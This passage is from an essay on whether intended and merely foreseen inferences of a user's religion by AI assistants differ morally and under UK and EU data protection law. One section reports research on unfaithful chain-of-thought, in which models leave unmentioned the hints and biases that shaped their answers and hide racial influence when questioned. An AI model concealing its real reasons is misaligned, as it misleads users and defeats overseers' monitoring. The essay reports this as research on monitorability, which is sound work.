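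A common test of whether someone intends an effect is whether they would still act if the effect did not occur. If Kamm is right, this test fails. The hosts would cancel the party if their guests weren't going to feel indebted, but they don't aim to make them feel indebted. Similarly, a developer who would drop a meal planner if it stopped revealing users' religion might not be aiming to find out their religion.

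Suppose a developer can afford to run a free meal planner only because it expects the conversations to reveal users' religion and so bring in money. Whether this resembles the party depends on how the developer makes the money. If the model's inferences happen to make the menus more appealing, and more users then pay for an upgrade, the case closely resembles the party, because nobody takes any extra step to obtain or use the inferences. If the developer sells advertisers access to Muslim users, it has to identify those users to make the sale, so the inference is a means in its plan, even if the model first drew it without being asked.

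The amount of revenue may also matter. Kamm defends the hosts by arguing that the guests only remove a problem they created. She contrasts this with using people to become better off than one would be without them. Revenue that only covers the cost of serving those users fits her defence better than profit does.

Liao doubts that the category excuses much. He imagines inviting a rich friend to an expensive restaurant, expecting the friend to insist on paying. His aim is for them to have a good time together, but he still seems to be taking advantage of the friend.

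Liao also doubts that Kamm's category covers the case she designed it for. In Thomson's loop case, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side track that leads back to them. The trolley will stop only because it hits one person on the side track. Kamm says the bystander aims only to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front. Liao finds this implausible, because anyone in that position would want the five not to be hit at all. Similarly, most businesses aim to offer a product that makes money. If a business depends on a profitable inference, that inference will probably fall outside Kamm's category, even if the developer says that it aims only to offer meal plans and that revenue solves a separate problem.

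### Two assistants with identical records

Suppose two assistants receive the request for dinners after sunset during Ramadan. They suggest the same seven dinners and store the same note, "wants dinner after sunset this month". One developer wants the note to help its assistant plan the following week. The other wants it to identify Muslim users, and the note is enough to do so. As before, treat each assistant and its developer as having a single plan, and suppose that nobody uses either note any further.

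| View | The act | The agent | The policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention does not affect permissibility | Both may store the note, or neither may | The developer seeking religion may be more at fault | Base the rule on effects and justifications |
| Intention affects permissibility | Storing the note to learn religion is harder to justify, if this harms or wrongs the user | The developer seeking religion is more at fault | May forbid seeking religion, but need not |

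The first view may still rule out some intended inferences. Scanlon describes a man who confides in a friend who seems sympathetic but finds his troubles ludicrous and is planning to turn them into a comic novel. Scanlon thinks it can be wrong to let the man go on talking, even if nothing comes of the novel, because he is confiding on a false assumption. Similarly, a user might not have asked for the dinners had they known that the assistant was looking for signs of their religion. On this account, the wrong is continuing the conversation on a false assumption, and the developer could avoid it by telling users what the assistant is looking for.

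A version of double effect could also ignore intention and depend on whether a harm actually serves as a means. Nye's *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism* contrasts this kind of objective approach with "subjective" readings, on which our moral reasons depend on what we intend. The objective version would treat the two assistants alike, since neither note has yet led to anything. But it could give odd results later. If the first developer's notes happened to bring in money because they revealed users' religion, while the second developer's list never sold, it would count more heavily against the developer who had never sought the information. Thomson thought it obvious that a doctrine based only on the order of causes had no future.

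People who think intention matters can still write a policy that ignores it. McMahan imagines a commander who has good reason to destroy a military target beside a children's hospital. One pilot would bomb it for the right reason but would probably miss. The other would hit it, but only to kill the children and spread terror. McMahan thinks the second pilot would act wrongly but that the commander may still send him, because the mission matters more than the pilot's motives. Walen likewise denies that encouraging a wrongful act is always wrong. Someone writing a specification is in some ways like the commander, and could judge developers' practices mainly by how much they expose users. But the commander badly needs the second pilot, whereas a company seldom needs a developer who wants to list people by religion.

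### Whether seeking an attribute leads to more inference

The two assistants would probably soon behave differently, because only the second would look for another clue if a message lacked one. So intention may matter indirectly, through its effect on behavior. An assistant that seeks an attribute will keep trying until it finds it, while one that infers it only as a by-product should stop when its task is done. This resembles Nagel's remark about twisting harder if the first twist fails, but he thought it wrong to aim at an evil even if the first twist was enough.

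A simple calculation partly supports the argument. Suppose each exchange has an independent 10% chance of revealing the user's religion. An assistant that needs one exchange to plan dinner has a 10% chance of learning it, while one that draws the conversation out to ten exchanges has a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if the user comes back for a new plan every week for a year, even the first assistant's chance rises above 99%. In practice it would probably be lower, because some people reveal little however often they write. Still, an assistant can keep learning about the user incidentally for as long as the tasks continue, which may be years.

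The experiments described earlier don't show how much more a chatbot learns about people when it seeks the information. The chatbot built by Staab and colleagues might have learned some of the same facts without its hidden task, and in the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, memory alone led users to disclose more. A better test would run the same model with the same users, with and without a hidden goal, and compare how much it learned.

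Some people intend a result but would not try again if they failed. Liao imagines a party guest whose enemy asks him to pass the nuts. The guest knows that the enemy has a deadly nut allergy and passes them in the hope of killing him. He intends to kill, even though he wouldn't try anything else if the enemy decided not to eat them. A developer could likewise have its assistant guess each user's religion once, from the first message, and never try again. The developer would intend the inference, but the argument from persistence would give no reason to treat it more strictly than an inference that was only a by-product.

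Persistence can also be useful, as when an assistant keeps asking which foods to avoid until the user answers. An assistant trying to learn a personal attribute may stop once it has learned it, while one that writes careless notes to caterers could reveal the user's religion to a new caterer every week.

The argument therefore supports limits on questions and searches that the task doesn't need, whatever their purpose. Thomson and Scanlon could accept such limits, because the extra questions affect users directly. A developer's intention is still useful evidence of how its assistant will behave in conversations that nobody has checked. But in the case of the two identical records, the second developer's intention led to no extra questions or searches, because the first message already contained what it wanted to know.

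## Whose intention counts when a model draws the inference

It is convenient to treat an assistant and the people behind it as having a single plan. But at least four parties can have plans of their own:

- the model, which reads the request and writes the menu;
- the model company, which trained the model;
- the app business, which built the meal planner on top of the model and gave it instructions;
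- the user, who asked for the dinners.

One company may fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does when people use its models in ChatGPT. In the religion log, the developer who wanted the list was the app business.

One party can intend an inference that another only foresees. The table assumes that models can have intentions, which is disputed.

| Version | Model | Model company | App business | User |
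|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | Foreseen, if drawn at all | Foreseen | Foreseen | Foreseen or unforeseen |
| Pork-free menu | Intended, as a means | Foreseen, or intended if it trained the model to do this | Foreseen | Intended, if "Ramadan" was a hint |
| Religion log | Intended, as a means of obeying | Foreseen | Intended | Probably unforeseen |
| Caterer's note | Foreseen or unforeseen | Foreseen | Foreseen, if it tested such notes | Probably unforeseen |

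A model company that sells access to thousands of businesses can expect some of them to log people's religion, even if it doesn't know which businesses will. Sometimes only the user intends an inference. An office manager might paste a colleague's request for late dinners into a recipe app and ask what religion the colleague is. The business that runs the app at most foresaw that somebody would try this.

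A rule against intended inferences therefore has to specify whose intention counts. The rule allows the office manager's question if only the app business's intention counts, but it forbids even the pork-free menu if any party's intention is enough.

There may also be no human who intended the inference. Suppose the model company rewards the model for menus that users rate highly, and the model learns that working out people's religion gets better ratings. The company wants satisfied users, and the app business sees only the ratings. If models can't have intentions, nobody intended the inference, even though the menus depend on it. Data protection law avoids part of this problem by looking at the purposes of the controller, the body that decides why and how to process personal data.

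### Whether a developer can still plead surprise

Huang and colleagues found that replies from all five models they tested revealed private attributes. A company that has read those results can't honestly call leaks like the caterer's note unforeseen, even if it doesn't know whose religion will be revealed. If one note in a hundred reveals someone's religion, a business that sends 10,000 notes should expect about a hundred exposures. The company could object that the test used other models and an unusually determined guesser. Those differences are a good reason to test its own notes, but they don't justify expecting no leaks.

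A company that never read the evidence may truthfully say that it didn't foresee the leak. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) discuss a similar excuse in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. A doctor believes that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warnings he had received. The patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by the probabilities he should have believed, had he read the warnings.

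Their measure of blame depends on what else the agent could have done:

blame = d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much less likely the bad result would have been under an alternative, and c is the extra cost of that alternative (or zero if it cost less). N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N gives the costs less weight. The agent's blame is the highest figure among the alternatives.

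Suppose the caterer would work out the user's religion 60% of the time from a note that mentions sunset, and 20% of the time from one that says "half past seven". The second wording has no extra cost, so d is 0.4 and the blame relative to that wording is 0.4. Ordering no food would have lowered the probability by 0.6, but if that has a cost of 5 and N is 10, the blame relative to that option is only 0.3. The overall blame is the higher figure, 0.4, whether or not anyone wanted the caterer to know.

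Developers may also argue that they couldn't have predicted exactly how a harm came about. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, rejects this argument for harms caused by autonomous AI agents, because the argument puts responsibility in the wrong place. A company can predict that notes will expose some users without predicting that one caterer will connect sunset with the date.

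### A formal test of intention

Foreseeing an inference is different from intending it. Computer scientists have tried to define the difference precisely enough to apply it to machines. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offered one definition, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues refined in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). The test is whether the agent would still have a reason to act as it did if the outcome were guaranteed anyway.

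In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. But he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

In simplified symbols, an agent that does *a* intends an outcome O if there is some alternative *b* for which

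value of *a* ≤ value of *b* with O fixed as *a* would have left it.

The values are averages over everything the agent thinks might happen. Some people act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone, so the definition also allows O to be part of a group of outcomes. The group has to be the smallest that works, because otherwise Alice's car could be grouped with the insurance money and count as intended.

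The test can be applied to the dinner request with made-up scores. In the plain plan, the assistant either writes the menu or writes nothing. Suitable dinners are worth 10 to the assistant, and writing the menu subtracts 1. In the pork-free menu, the assistant chooses whether to work out the user's religion before picking the dishes. Working it out subtracts 1 and leads to a menu worth 10, while skipping that step leads to a general menu worth 6.

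| Version | What the assistant did | The alternative | The alternative, if the assistant knew the user's religion anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Pork-free menu | 9 | 6 | 10 |

In the plain plan, knowing the user's religion would not improve the alternative, so the assistant didn't intend the inference. In the pork-free menu, knowing the user's religion would make the alternative better than what the assistant did. An assistant that already knew it would skip the work, so the assistant in this case intended the inference.

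These results agree with Bratman's marks of intention. Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if it lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values, which is quicker to check. In the pork-free menu, the user's religion lies on the path from the request to a good dinner, but in the plain plan it leads to nothing the assistant values. Their definition also excludes anything the agent couldn't affect. If the user opens with "I'm Muslim", the assistant will know the user's religion whatever it does, so it can't have intended to find out.

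The definition has two weaknesses. One is that its answer can depend on how somebody describes the situation, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show, so the closeness problem remains in the choice of variables. In Thomson's loop case, the bystander intends only to hit the man on the side track if the description separates the hit from his death, but intends his death if it treats them as one event. An analyst could likewise decide whether the assistant intended to learn the user's religion by treating "keeping the Ramadan fast" and "being Muslim" as one fact or two.

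What someone intends also depends on which alternatives count. In another of their examples, someone takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. An app business could use the same reasoning to claim that it never intended to log religion, if every product it had seriously considered would have logged it too.

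### Double effect as a computer program

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) states the doctrine in formal logic so that a program could check an action against it. Its conditions are close to Mangan's four, except that the benefits must outweigh the harms by a set amount.

They tested the program on two trolley cases, counting each death as −1 and requiring a net benefit of more than 0.5. It approved diverting the trolley from two people towards one. It rejected pushing one person in front of the trolley to save the two, because that person's death was a means of stopping the trolley. Each logical check they timed took less than a second.

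To decide whether one effect is a means to another, the program deletes all its information about the people and objects involved in the first effect. If the second effect no longer follows, the first was a means. This test gives a strange result for the caterer's note, where the bad effect is that the caterer learns the user's religion. If the program deletes the caterer, no dinner arrives, so revealing the religion seems to be a means of getting dinner. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their definition is far from perfect and that it becomes less intuitive when the two effects have an object in common.

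A more basic difficulty is that someone has to tell the program what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of them has learned to like killing dogs. Only the other car complies with the doctrine of double effect, and nobody could tell this from what the cars did. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord conclude that nobody could verify a system that is a complete black box. An engineer could ask the system to state its intentions but would then have to trust the answer.

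Their logic also could not handle uncertainty, a serious gap when the conclusion is that a user is *probably* Muslim. In *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019) later sketched an algorithm to help automate proofs in the same logic, but better proofs would still not show what a language model intends.

### Risky agents without intentions

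Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should stop looking for a machine's intentions, because current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do. If liability depended on intention, companies could escape it by giving the work to a program.

Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies, both familiar from other areas of law. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they could ignore intention and require the people who design and use the program to take reasonable care. The law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual state of mind, partly because people who fear punishment may censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and doesn't hold back out of fear.

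Ayres and Balkin apply this mainly to defamation and copyright, but it extends naturally to sensitive inferences. Each company would owe a duty that fits its role. The model company might have to test for leaks and train the model to avoid them, and the app business might have to word its notes to caterers carefully. A warning to users would not excuse a careless design. The office manager would still be responsible for his own purpose, because Ayres and Balkin accept that people who write prompts have intentions. They would treat a prompt designed to produce defamatory material about a public figure as proof of malice.

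The presumption of intent fits badly with double effect. If a program is presumed to intend everything foreseeable, a ban on intended inferences would cover the inference in the plain plan as well as the one in the religion log. American tort law already goes some way in this direction. According to a legal summary that Ayres and Balkin cite, someone who goes ahead knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having wanted it. The requirement of reasonable care is more useful, since it would allow seven harmless dinners and could still rule out a careless note.

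In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would keep more of the idea of machine intention. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed strategies, and they propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. This wouldn't make the system a legal person. With these factors, the law could distinguish an assistant that keeps looking for clues about religion from one that merely writes a menu, which it can't do with a blanket presumption.

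Another reply is that rules for companies don't settle how the model should behave. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing AI agents to obey human laws themselves. A model specification similarly sets rules for the model itself, so it has to state what the model should do when the app business asks for a religion log, even if only the business is answerable in court.

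### What could show a model's purpose

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems the obvious place to look for a purpose. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers can monitor this reasoning for an intent to misbehave, though some misbehaviour will get through. If an assistant writes "the user is Muslim, so no pork", that is good evidence that it used the inference, but not mentioning religion is much weaker evidence that it didn't.

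A model's written reasoning is faithful only if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the alternative as a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. To look for shortcuts, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as an answer suggested by the user. When the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

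Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions and six types of hint. The models acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. In earlier results that Young cites, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The rates depend partly on the grader, since three ways of classifying the same responses differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

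Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If that pattern is general, the pork-free menu would be hard to check, because "Ramadan" is a helpful hint there and the model would probably not acknowledge using it.

The reply that the user sees is even worse evidence. A rough keyword count found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning from Young's models and 28.6% of their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that the reasoning and the answer diverged in 55.4% of 10,506 cases from the same 12 models, ranging from 19.6% to 94.7% across models. A company that can read the private reasoning may therefore know much more than the user about what its assistant used.

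*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. Several leading models did well on two measures: whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything needed to reach the same output. But those models were working on hard problems, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that a task's difficulty affects how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer. Leaving pork out of a menu is easy, so a model may not need to write down any reasoning to do it. The model could also write that it chose chicken because it is cheap and quick, and anyone could reproduce the menu from that reasoning even if the user's religion had influenced the choice.

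The evidence may also get worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

Another approach is to change the attribute and see whether the reply changes. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, did this with seven models deciding on job applicants, loans and university admissions. In the loan test, they changed one sentence about an applicant's religion and kept the finances the same. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the change flipped its decision, it cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications, it called the same level of debt an insurmountable problem for one applicant and acceptable for the other.

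This test can detect an influence that the written reasoning omits, but it doesn't show that the influence was intended. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, and they warn that changing the sentences may alter more than the attribute being tested. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't establish intent either. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, found that chatbots' recommendations reflected users' race even when users had revealed it by accident, and that the chatbots' answers obscured this when users asked.

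The test by Ward and colleagues comes closer to identifying purpose because it tells the model that an outcome is already assured and checks whether its behaviour changes. They asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the purpose of its first answer was to get the user to seek help.

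The same test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that the name made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. Adding "I'm Muslim" to the dinner request has the same problem, because it tells the model the user's religion but also introduces the word "Muslim", which may itself affect the response. And if the assistant had already silently inferred the user's religion, the menu might not change.

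A better comparison might be a non-Muslim user cooking for Muslim in-laws during Ramadan. If the assistant still leaves out pork, it can plan a suitable menu without concluding that the user is Muslim. That wouldn't prove it planned the original menu without drawing that conclusion.

The training objective is evidence too, mainly of what the model company wanted. If the company rewarded the model for using a religion that users had only hinted at, it intended such inferences in general, even if it never thought about meal planners. But a model may learn a different goal from the one it was trained for. Ward and colleagues discuss agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, one agent ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained with the coin in varied places went for it.

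The app business often leaves clearer evidence of its intention than the other three parties do, because it has to tell the model what to record. If it instructs the model to fill in each user's religion, the model can read the purpose, or something close to it, in the instruction. A specification could require the model to refuse such an instruction without anyone deciding whether models have intentions. But if the business asks only for a note of mealtimes, as in the case of the two identical records, nothing the model can read would reveal the purpose.

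## Certainty and intent tests in data protection law

Regulators wrote rules about inferences before most people had used an AI assistant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the EU and, in a slightly different version, in the UK, gives extra protection to special category data. Article 9 lists the categories, which include religion, health, ethnicity, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. A profile entry that reads "Muslim" is plainly special category data, but the Ramadan dinner request is harder to classify because it mentions only meals.

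The classification matters because Article 9 bans processing special category data unless one of ten conditions applies. Processing covers almost anything a business does with data, including storing them. The best-known condition is explicit consent, and most of the others require the processing to be necessary for a particular purpose. According to *What are the rules on special category data?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), "necessary" means more than useful, and a business can't meet the standard by pointing to its own business model. If no condition applies, the business has to change its plans, however good its reasons.

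### The ICO's two tests

The ICO published detailed guidance on special category data on November 14, 2019. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, summarised its approach to inferences. Data counted as special category data if an organisation could infer a sensitive attribute from it with "a reasonable degree of certainty", but not if the organisation could make only an "educated guess". If the organisation processed the data in order to draw such an inference, however, the data counted at any level of confidence.

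The bloggers expected difficulty because the line between an educated guess and reasonable certainty was unclear. The wording in Fox Rothschild's *UK ICO provides guidance on processing sensitive information* helps only a little, because an inference that didn't have to be "a cast-iron certainty" still leaves a wide range of possible thresholds.

On April 9, 2024, the ICO removed certainty from its test for special category data. Under the ICO's guidance, *What is special category data?*, information still counts if it clearly reveals something definite. For example, the statement that Mr X is married to Mr Y reveals their sexual orientation. Otherwise, information counts if the organisation intends to draw an inference linked to one of the categories, or to treat someone differently because of one, however confident it is in the inference.

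The ICO gives the example of a social media user who posts that they are at a place of worship. The post suggests the user's faith but doesn't prove it, so by itself it is unlikely to be special category data. If the platform chooses to infer the user's religion from the post, or sends them advertising on that basis, it is processing special category data. Similarly, a business can keep surnames in a customer database without meeting an Article 9 condition, even though many surnames suggest an ethnicity.

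Most foreseen inferences therefore fall outside Article 9 in the UK. The developer of the plain plan is like a platform that only hosts the post. The religion log falls within Article 9, and so does the pork-free menu, because the assistant treats the user differently based on an inferred religion. The second half of the test also covers an assistant that reaches a conclusion without trying and only then finds it useful. Once the assistant acts on the conclusion, Article 9 applies to the business even if nobody set out to learn anything.

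That is a strict result for a harmless menu. No Article 9 condition covers giving customers what they asked for, so the app would normally need the user's explicit consent, and a hint such as "Ramadan" isn't an express statement of agreement. The app could avoid this requirement by asking which foods to leave out and not inferring a reason from the answer.

The ICO also has advice that fits the caterer's note. When an organisation draws no inference itself but there is an obvious risk that other people will, rightly or wrongly, the ICO tells it to think carefully about fairness and about whether it could do more to reduce the risk. This is much weaker than a ban, but it resembles Walzer's duty to minimise side effects.

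The ICO maintains that it has changed only its explanation, not its underlying position. That seems right for intended inferences but doubtful for foreseen ones. Suppose a business could infer its users' religion with reasonable certainty but never does. Under the 2019 guidance, the data counted as special category data. Now they count only if they "clearly" reveal the religion, and that word is the main part of the certainty test that remains. The test may also remain in the guidance on health, where the ICO says that an organisation could reasonably infer health data from an invoice for a series of physiotherapy sessions, without mentioning whether the organisation intends to.

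The guidance doesn't define intention, so the philosophical difficulties in separating intended from foreseen effects apply here too. It is also somewhat unclear about whose intention counts. In one place the ICO refers to whether "your processing intends to make an inference", which attributes the intention to the processing itself. If a model has learned from users' ratings to infer religion, a regulator might well treat the app business as intending the inferences once the business knew about them and kept the feature. But the test would then depend partly on foresight.

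### After the Data (Use and Access) Act

The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on June 19, 2025 and changed several parts of UK data protection law, but the ICO's test for inferences has not changed so far. The ICO's detailed guidance, *Special category data*, then carried a notice that it was under review. The ICO's short guide of the same name states that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force. Under that guide, the status of an inference still depends on whether the organisation is "intentionally drawing that inference" or intentionally treating someone differently because of it. On March 31, 2026, the ICO updated a draft on automated decisions, *When can we use special category data in our ADM?*, to reflect the Act. The draft repeats the April 2024 test almost word for word. The final version is due in winter 2026, according to *Technology*, the ICO's schedule of planned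 guidance.

The Act has made the test more important. Until this year, UK law generally prohibited significant decisions about people that a computer made alone. Since February 5, 2026, as Bevan Brittan's *Data Matters April 2026* (2026) explains, that prohibition has covered only decisions based at least partly on special category data. A lender whose software infers applicants' ethnicity on purpose still falls under it. A lender whose software never infers ethnicity, but predictably rejects more applicants from one ethnic group, may not. (Equality law could still apply.)

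### Why certainty is a poor test

A hypothetical example illustrates the problem with a test that depends on certainty. Two meal-planning apps have 100,000 users each. Muslims make up 6% of users on one app and 1% on the other. On both apps, 10% of Muslim users ask for dinners after sunset during Ramadan, and so do 0.1% of other users, such as nurses on late shifts.

| | App with 6% Muslim users | App with 1% Muslim users |
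|---|---|---|
| Muslims who make the request | 600 of 6,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| Others who make the request | 94 of 94,000 | 99 of 99,000 |
| Chance that a user who makes it is Muslim | 600 / 694, or about 86% | 100 / 199, or about 50% |

In general, if a share *b* of users are Muslim, and Muslims and others make the request at rates *m* and *n*, the chance is

*b* × *m* / (*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *n*).

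The request is the same in both apps and provides the same evidence about the user. But an 86% chance that the user is Muslim might pass for reasonable certainty, while a 50% chance is only even odds. Under the 2019 guidance, the same sentence could therefore be special category data in one app and ordinary data in the other. With a stricter threshold, the result would still depend on who uses the app. At 95%, the request would count as special category data only in apps where at least about 16% of users are Muslim.

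A business would also need to know how many of its users are Muslim before it could tell whether the request was sensitive. It could estimate the figure from a census, but people who use a recipe app may differ from the general population. It also could not safely rely on the model's confidence, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

The answer can change during a conversation too. Suppose a user of the second app later asks a question that Muslims are ten times as likely to ask as other people. If the two clues are independent, the chance that the user is Muslim rises from 50% to 91%. The legal status of the earlier request would then change, although nobody had decided to do anything with it.

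Finally, a certainty test gives the smallest minorities the least protection. If the second app labelled everyone who made the request as Muslim, it would be right about 100 people and wrong about 99. Anyone who wanted to discriminate against Muslims could still use the list, and the 99 people wrongly labelled would suffer too.

An intent test avoids these problems because a log of users' religion counts in either app. But it doesn't cover the first app's record of these 694 requests, which the old test might have covered. Anyone who steals that record has a fairly accurate list of Muslims, whether or not the app ever inferred their religion.

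### What a reader could deduce

The EU's Court of Justice requires neither certainty nor intent. Its reasoning begins with *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), case C-184/20. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law made the heads of publicly funded bodies declare their private interests, and an ethics commission put much of each declaration online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. The purpose was to expose conflicts of interest, but readers could often tell from a partner's name whether the official was gay.

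The Court held that publishing such names is processing of special category data. It is enough that the data can reveal someone's sexual orientation through "an intellectual operation involving comparison or deduction". Article 9 covers data "revealing" religion or politics but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could be read as requiring a closer link. The Court rejected this narrower reading, partly because it would have protected some attributes less than others.

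The Court also thought that publishing the names seemed to go beyond what was strictly necessary, because a declaration could say "spouse, cohabitee or partner" without naming anyone. It did not accept the Lithuanian commission's excuse that it lacked the staff to check every declaration itself. A developer who could reword a note to a caterer without losing anything would have an even weaker excuse.

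A year later the Court of Justice of the EU addressed intention directly in case C-252/21. Meta had been collecting data about Facebook users' visits to other websites and apps, including sites related to sensitive matters, and linking the data to the users' accounts. The Court stated in paragraph 69 that the ban in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the controller "is acting with the aim of obtaining information" in one of the special categories. It added in the next paragraph that the stated purpose is also irrelevant. Nine months later the ICO adopted a test that depends on intention. UK courts may consider these three judgments but don't have to follow them, because they date from after the UK had left the EU's legal system.

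The Court left a German court to determine whether the data Meta collected "actually allow such information to be revealed", rather than ruling that all of it was sensitive. The Court did make one exception depend on intention, but on the user's rather than the company's. Businesses may process sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public, and the Court held that the person must have intended to make the data public, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action. Visiting a website doesn't qualify. This requirement is closer to Rumbold and Wilson's claim that nobody waives a privacy right by accident than to Thomson's view.

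The third case concerned how probable the conclusion must be. The owner of the Lindenapotheke, a German pharmacy, sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that customers hadn't agreed to the processing of their health data. Because a customer might have been buying tablets for a relative or filling a medicine cabinet, Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, proposed a test much like the ICO's old one. According to Härting's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, Szpunar would have asked whether the data and the circumstances supported a conclusion about the customer's health "with a certain degree of certainty".

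The Court of Justice of the EU was less demanding. Its press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), explains that the order counts as health data even if there is only "a certain degree of probability" that the medicine is for the customer, or if it is for somebody else whose health the order could reveal. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription medicines and the GDPR* notes that the Court repeated its earlier point about accuracy and aims.

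The word "Ramadan" indicates a religion at least as directly as a packet of tablets indicates an illness. So in the EU, the plain plan probably involves special category data, even if the model never draws a conclusion about the user and the dinners are for identifiable Muslim in-laws. The app then needs an Article 9 condition. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 4 October 2024, C-21/23, Lindenapotheke*, points out that performing a contract isn't one, which usually leaves explicit consent.

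| Version | UK guidance, 2019 | UK guidance since April 2024 | EU judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain plan | Counts if the inference is reasonably certain | Doesn't count, unless the request clearly reveals religion | Probably counts |
| Pork-free menu | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Religion log | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Caterer's note | Counts if the inference is reasonably certain | Probably doesn't count, but fairness still matters | Probably counts |

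The EU approach can cover too much, which is the opposite weakness to the intent test. How much can be deduced from a text depends on the reader, and language models can deduce a lot. If data are sensitive whenever a capable model could deduce a sensitive attribute from them, a year of almost anyone's messages would qualify. A rule that covers nearly everything gives a developer little reason to treat a religion log differently from a recipe request. The Court might not go that far. Its three cases involved short inferences from a partner's name, a visit to a particular kind of website or a medicine, and none involved a conclusion pieced together from dozens of innocuous remarks.

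### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission considered undoing part of this case law. PYMNTS's *European Commission to Propose New Limitations to GDPR Rules* (2025) reported on November 10 that an internal draft of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, would have limited stronger protection to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute. A dinner request doesn't reveal one directly, so it would not have qualified. The Commission had dropped the change by the time it published its proposal on November 19, according to Brandstätter's *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* (2025).

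The proposal instead added an exception for AI. A new point in Article 9(2) would permit processing special category data "in the context of the development and operation of an AI system" or model, subject to conditions in a new Article 9(5). The Council of European Dentists quotes the text in CED (2026). Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus* describes what the controller would have to do.

1. It takes technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing such data.
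2. If some remain anyway, in the datasets or in the system itself, it removes them.
3. If removing them would be a disproportionate burden, it makes sure that they don't contribute to outputs and that neither the public nor any third party gets access to them.

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR* describes sensitive data that come along as a by-product as "residual" data. The exception lets a controller tolerate such data if it tries to avoid them, but does not apply if it wants the data for their own sake. Of all the European texts, this one comes closest to double effect with Walzer's extra duty.

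For the dinner request, the exception might cover the plain plan, where the conversation contains a clue to the user's religion but the assistant doesn't use it. It is less clear how a developer would avoid receiving such clues, since users type them in. The exception wouldn't cover the pork-free menu, because the inferred religion shapes the output. The religion log would fail every condition. The caterer's note would probably fail too if it let a third party work out the user's religion, even though nobody intended that.

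AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, criticises the exception, arguing that AI needs no such privilege because the present rules are sufficient. A formal opinion summarised by Addleshaw Goddard is less critical and recommends amendments to clarify the exception's scope and its relationship to the EU's AI Act.

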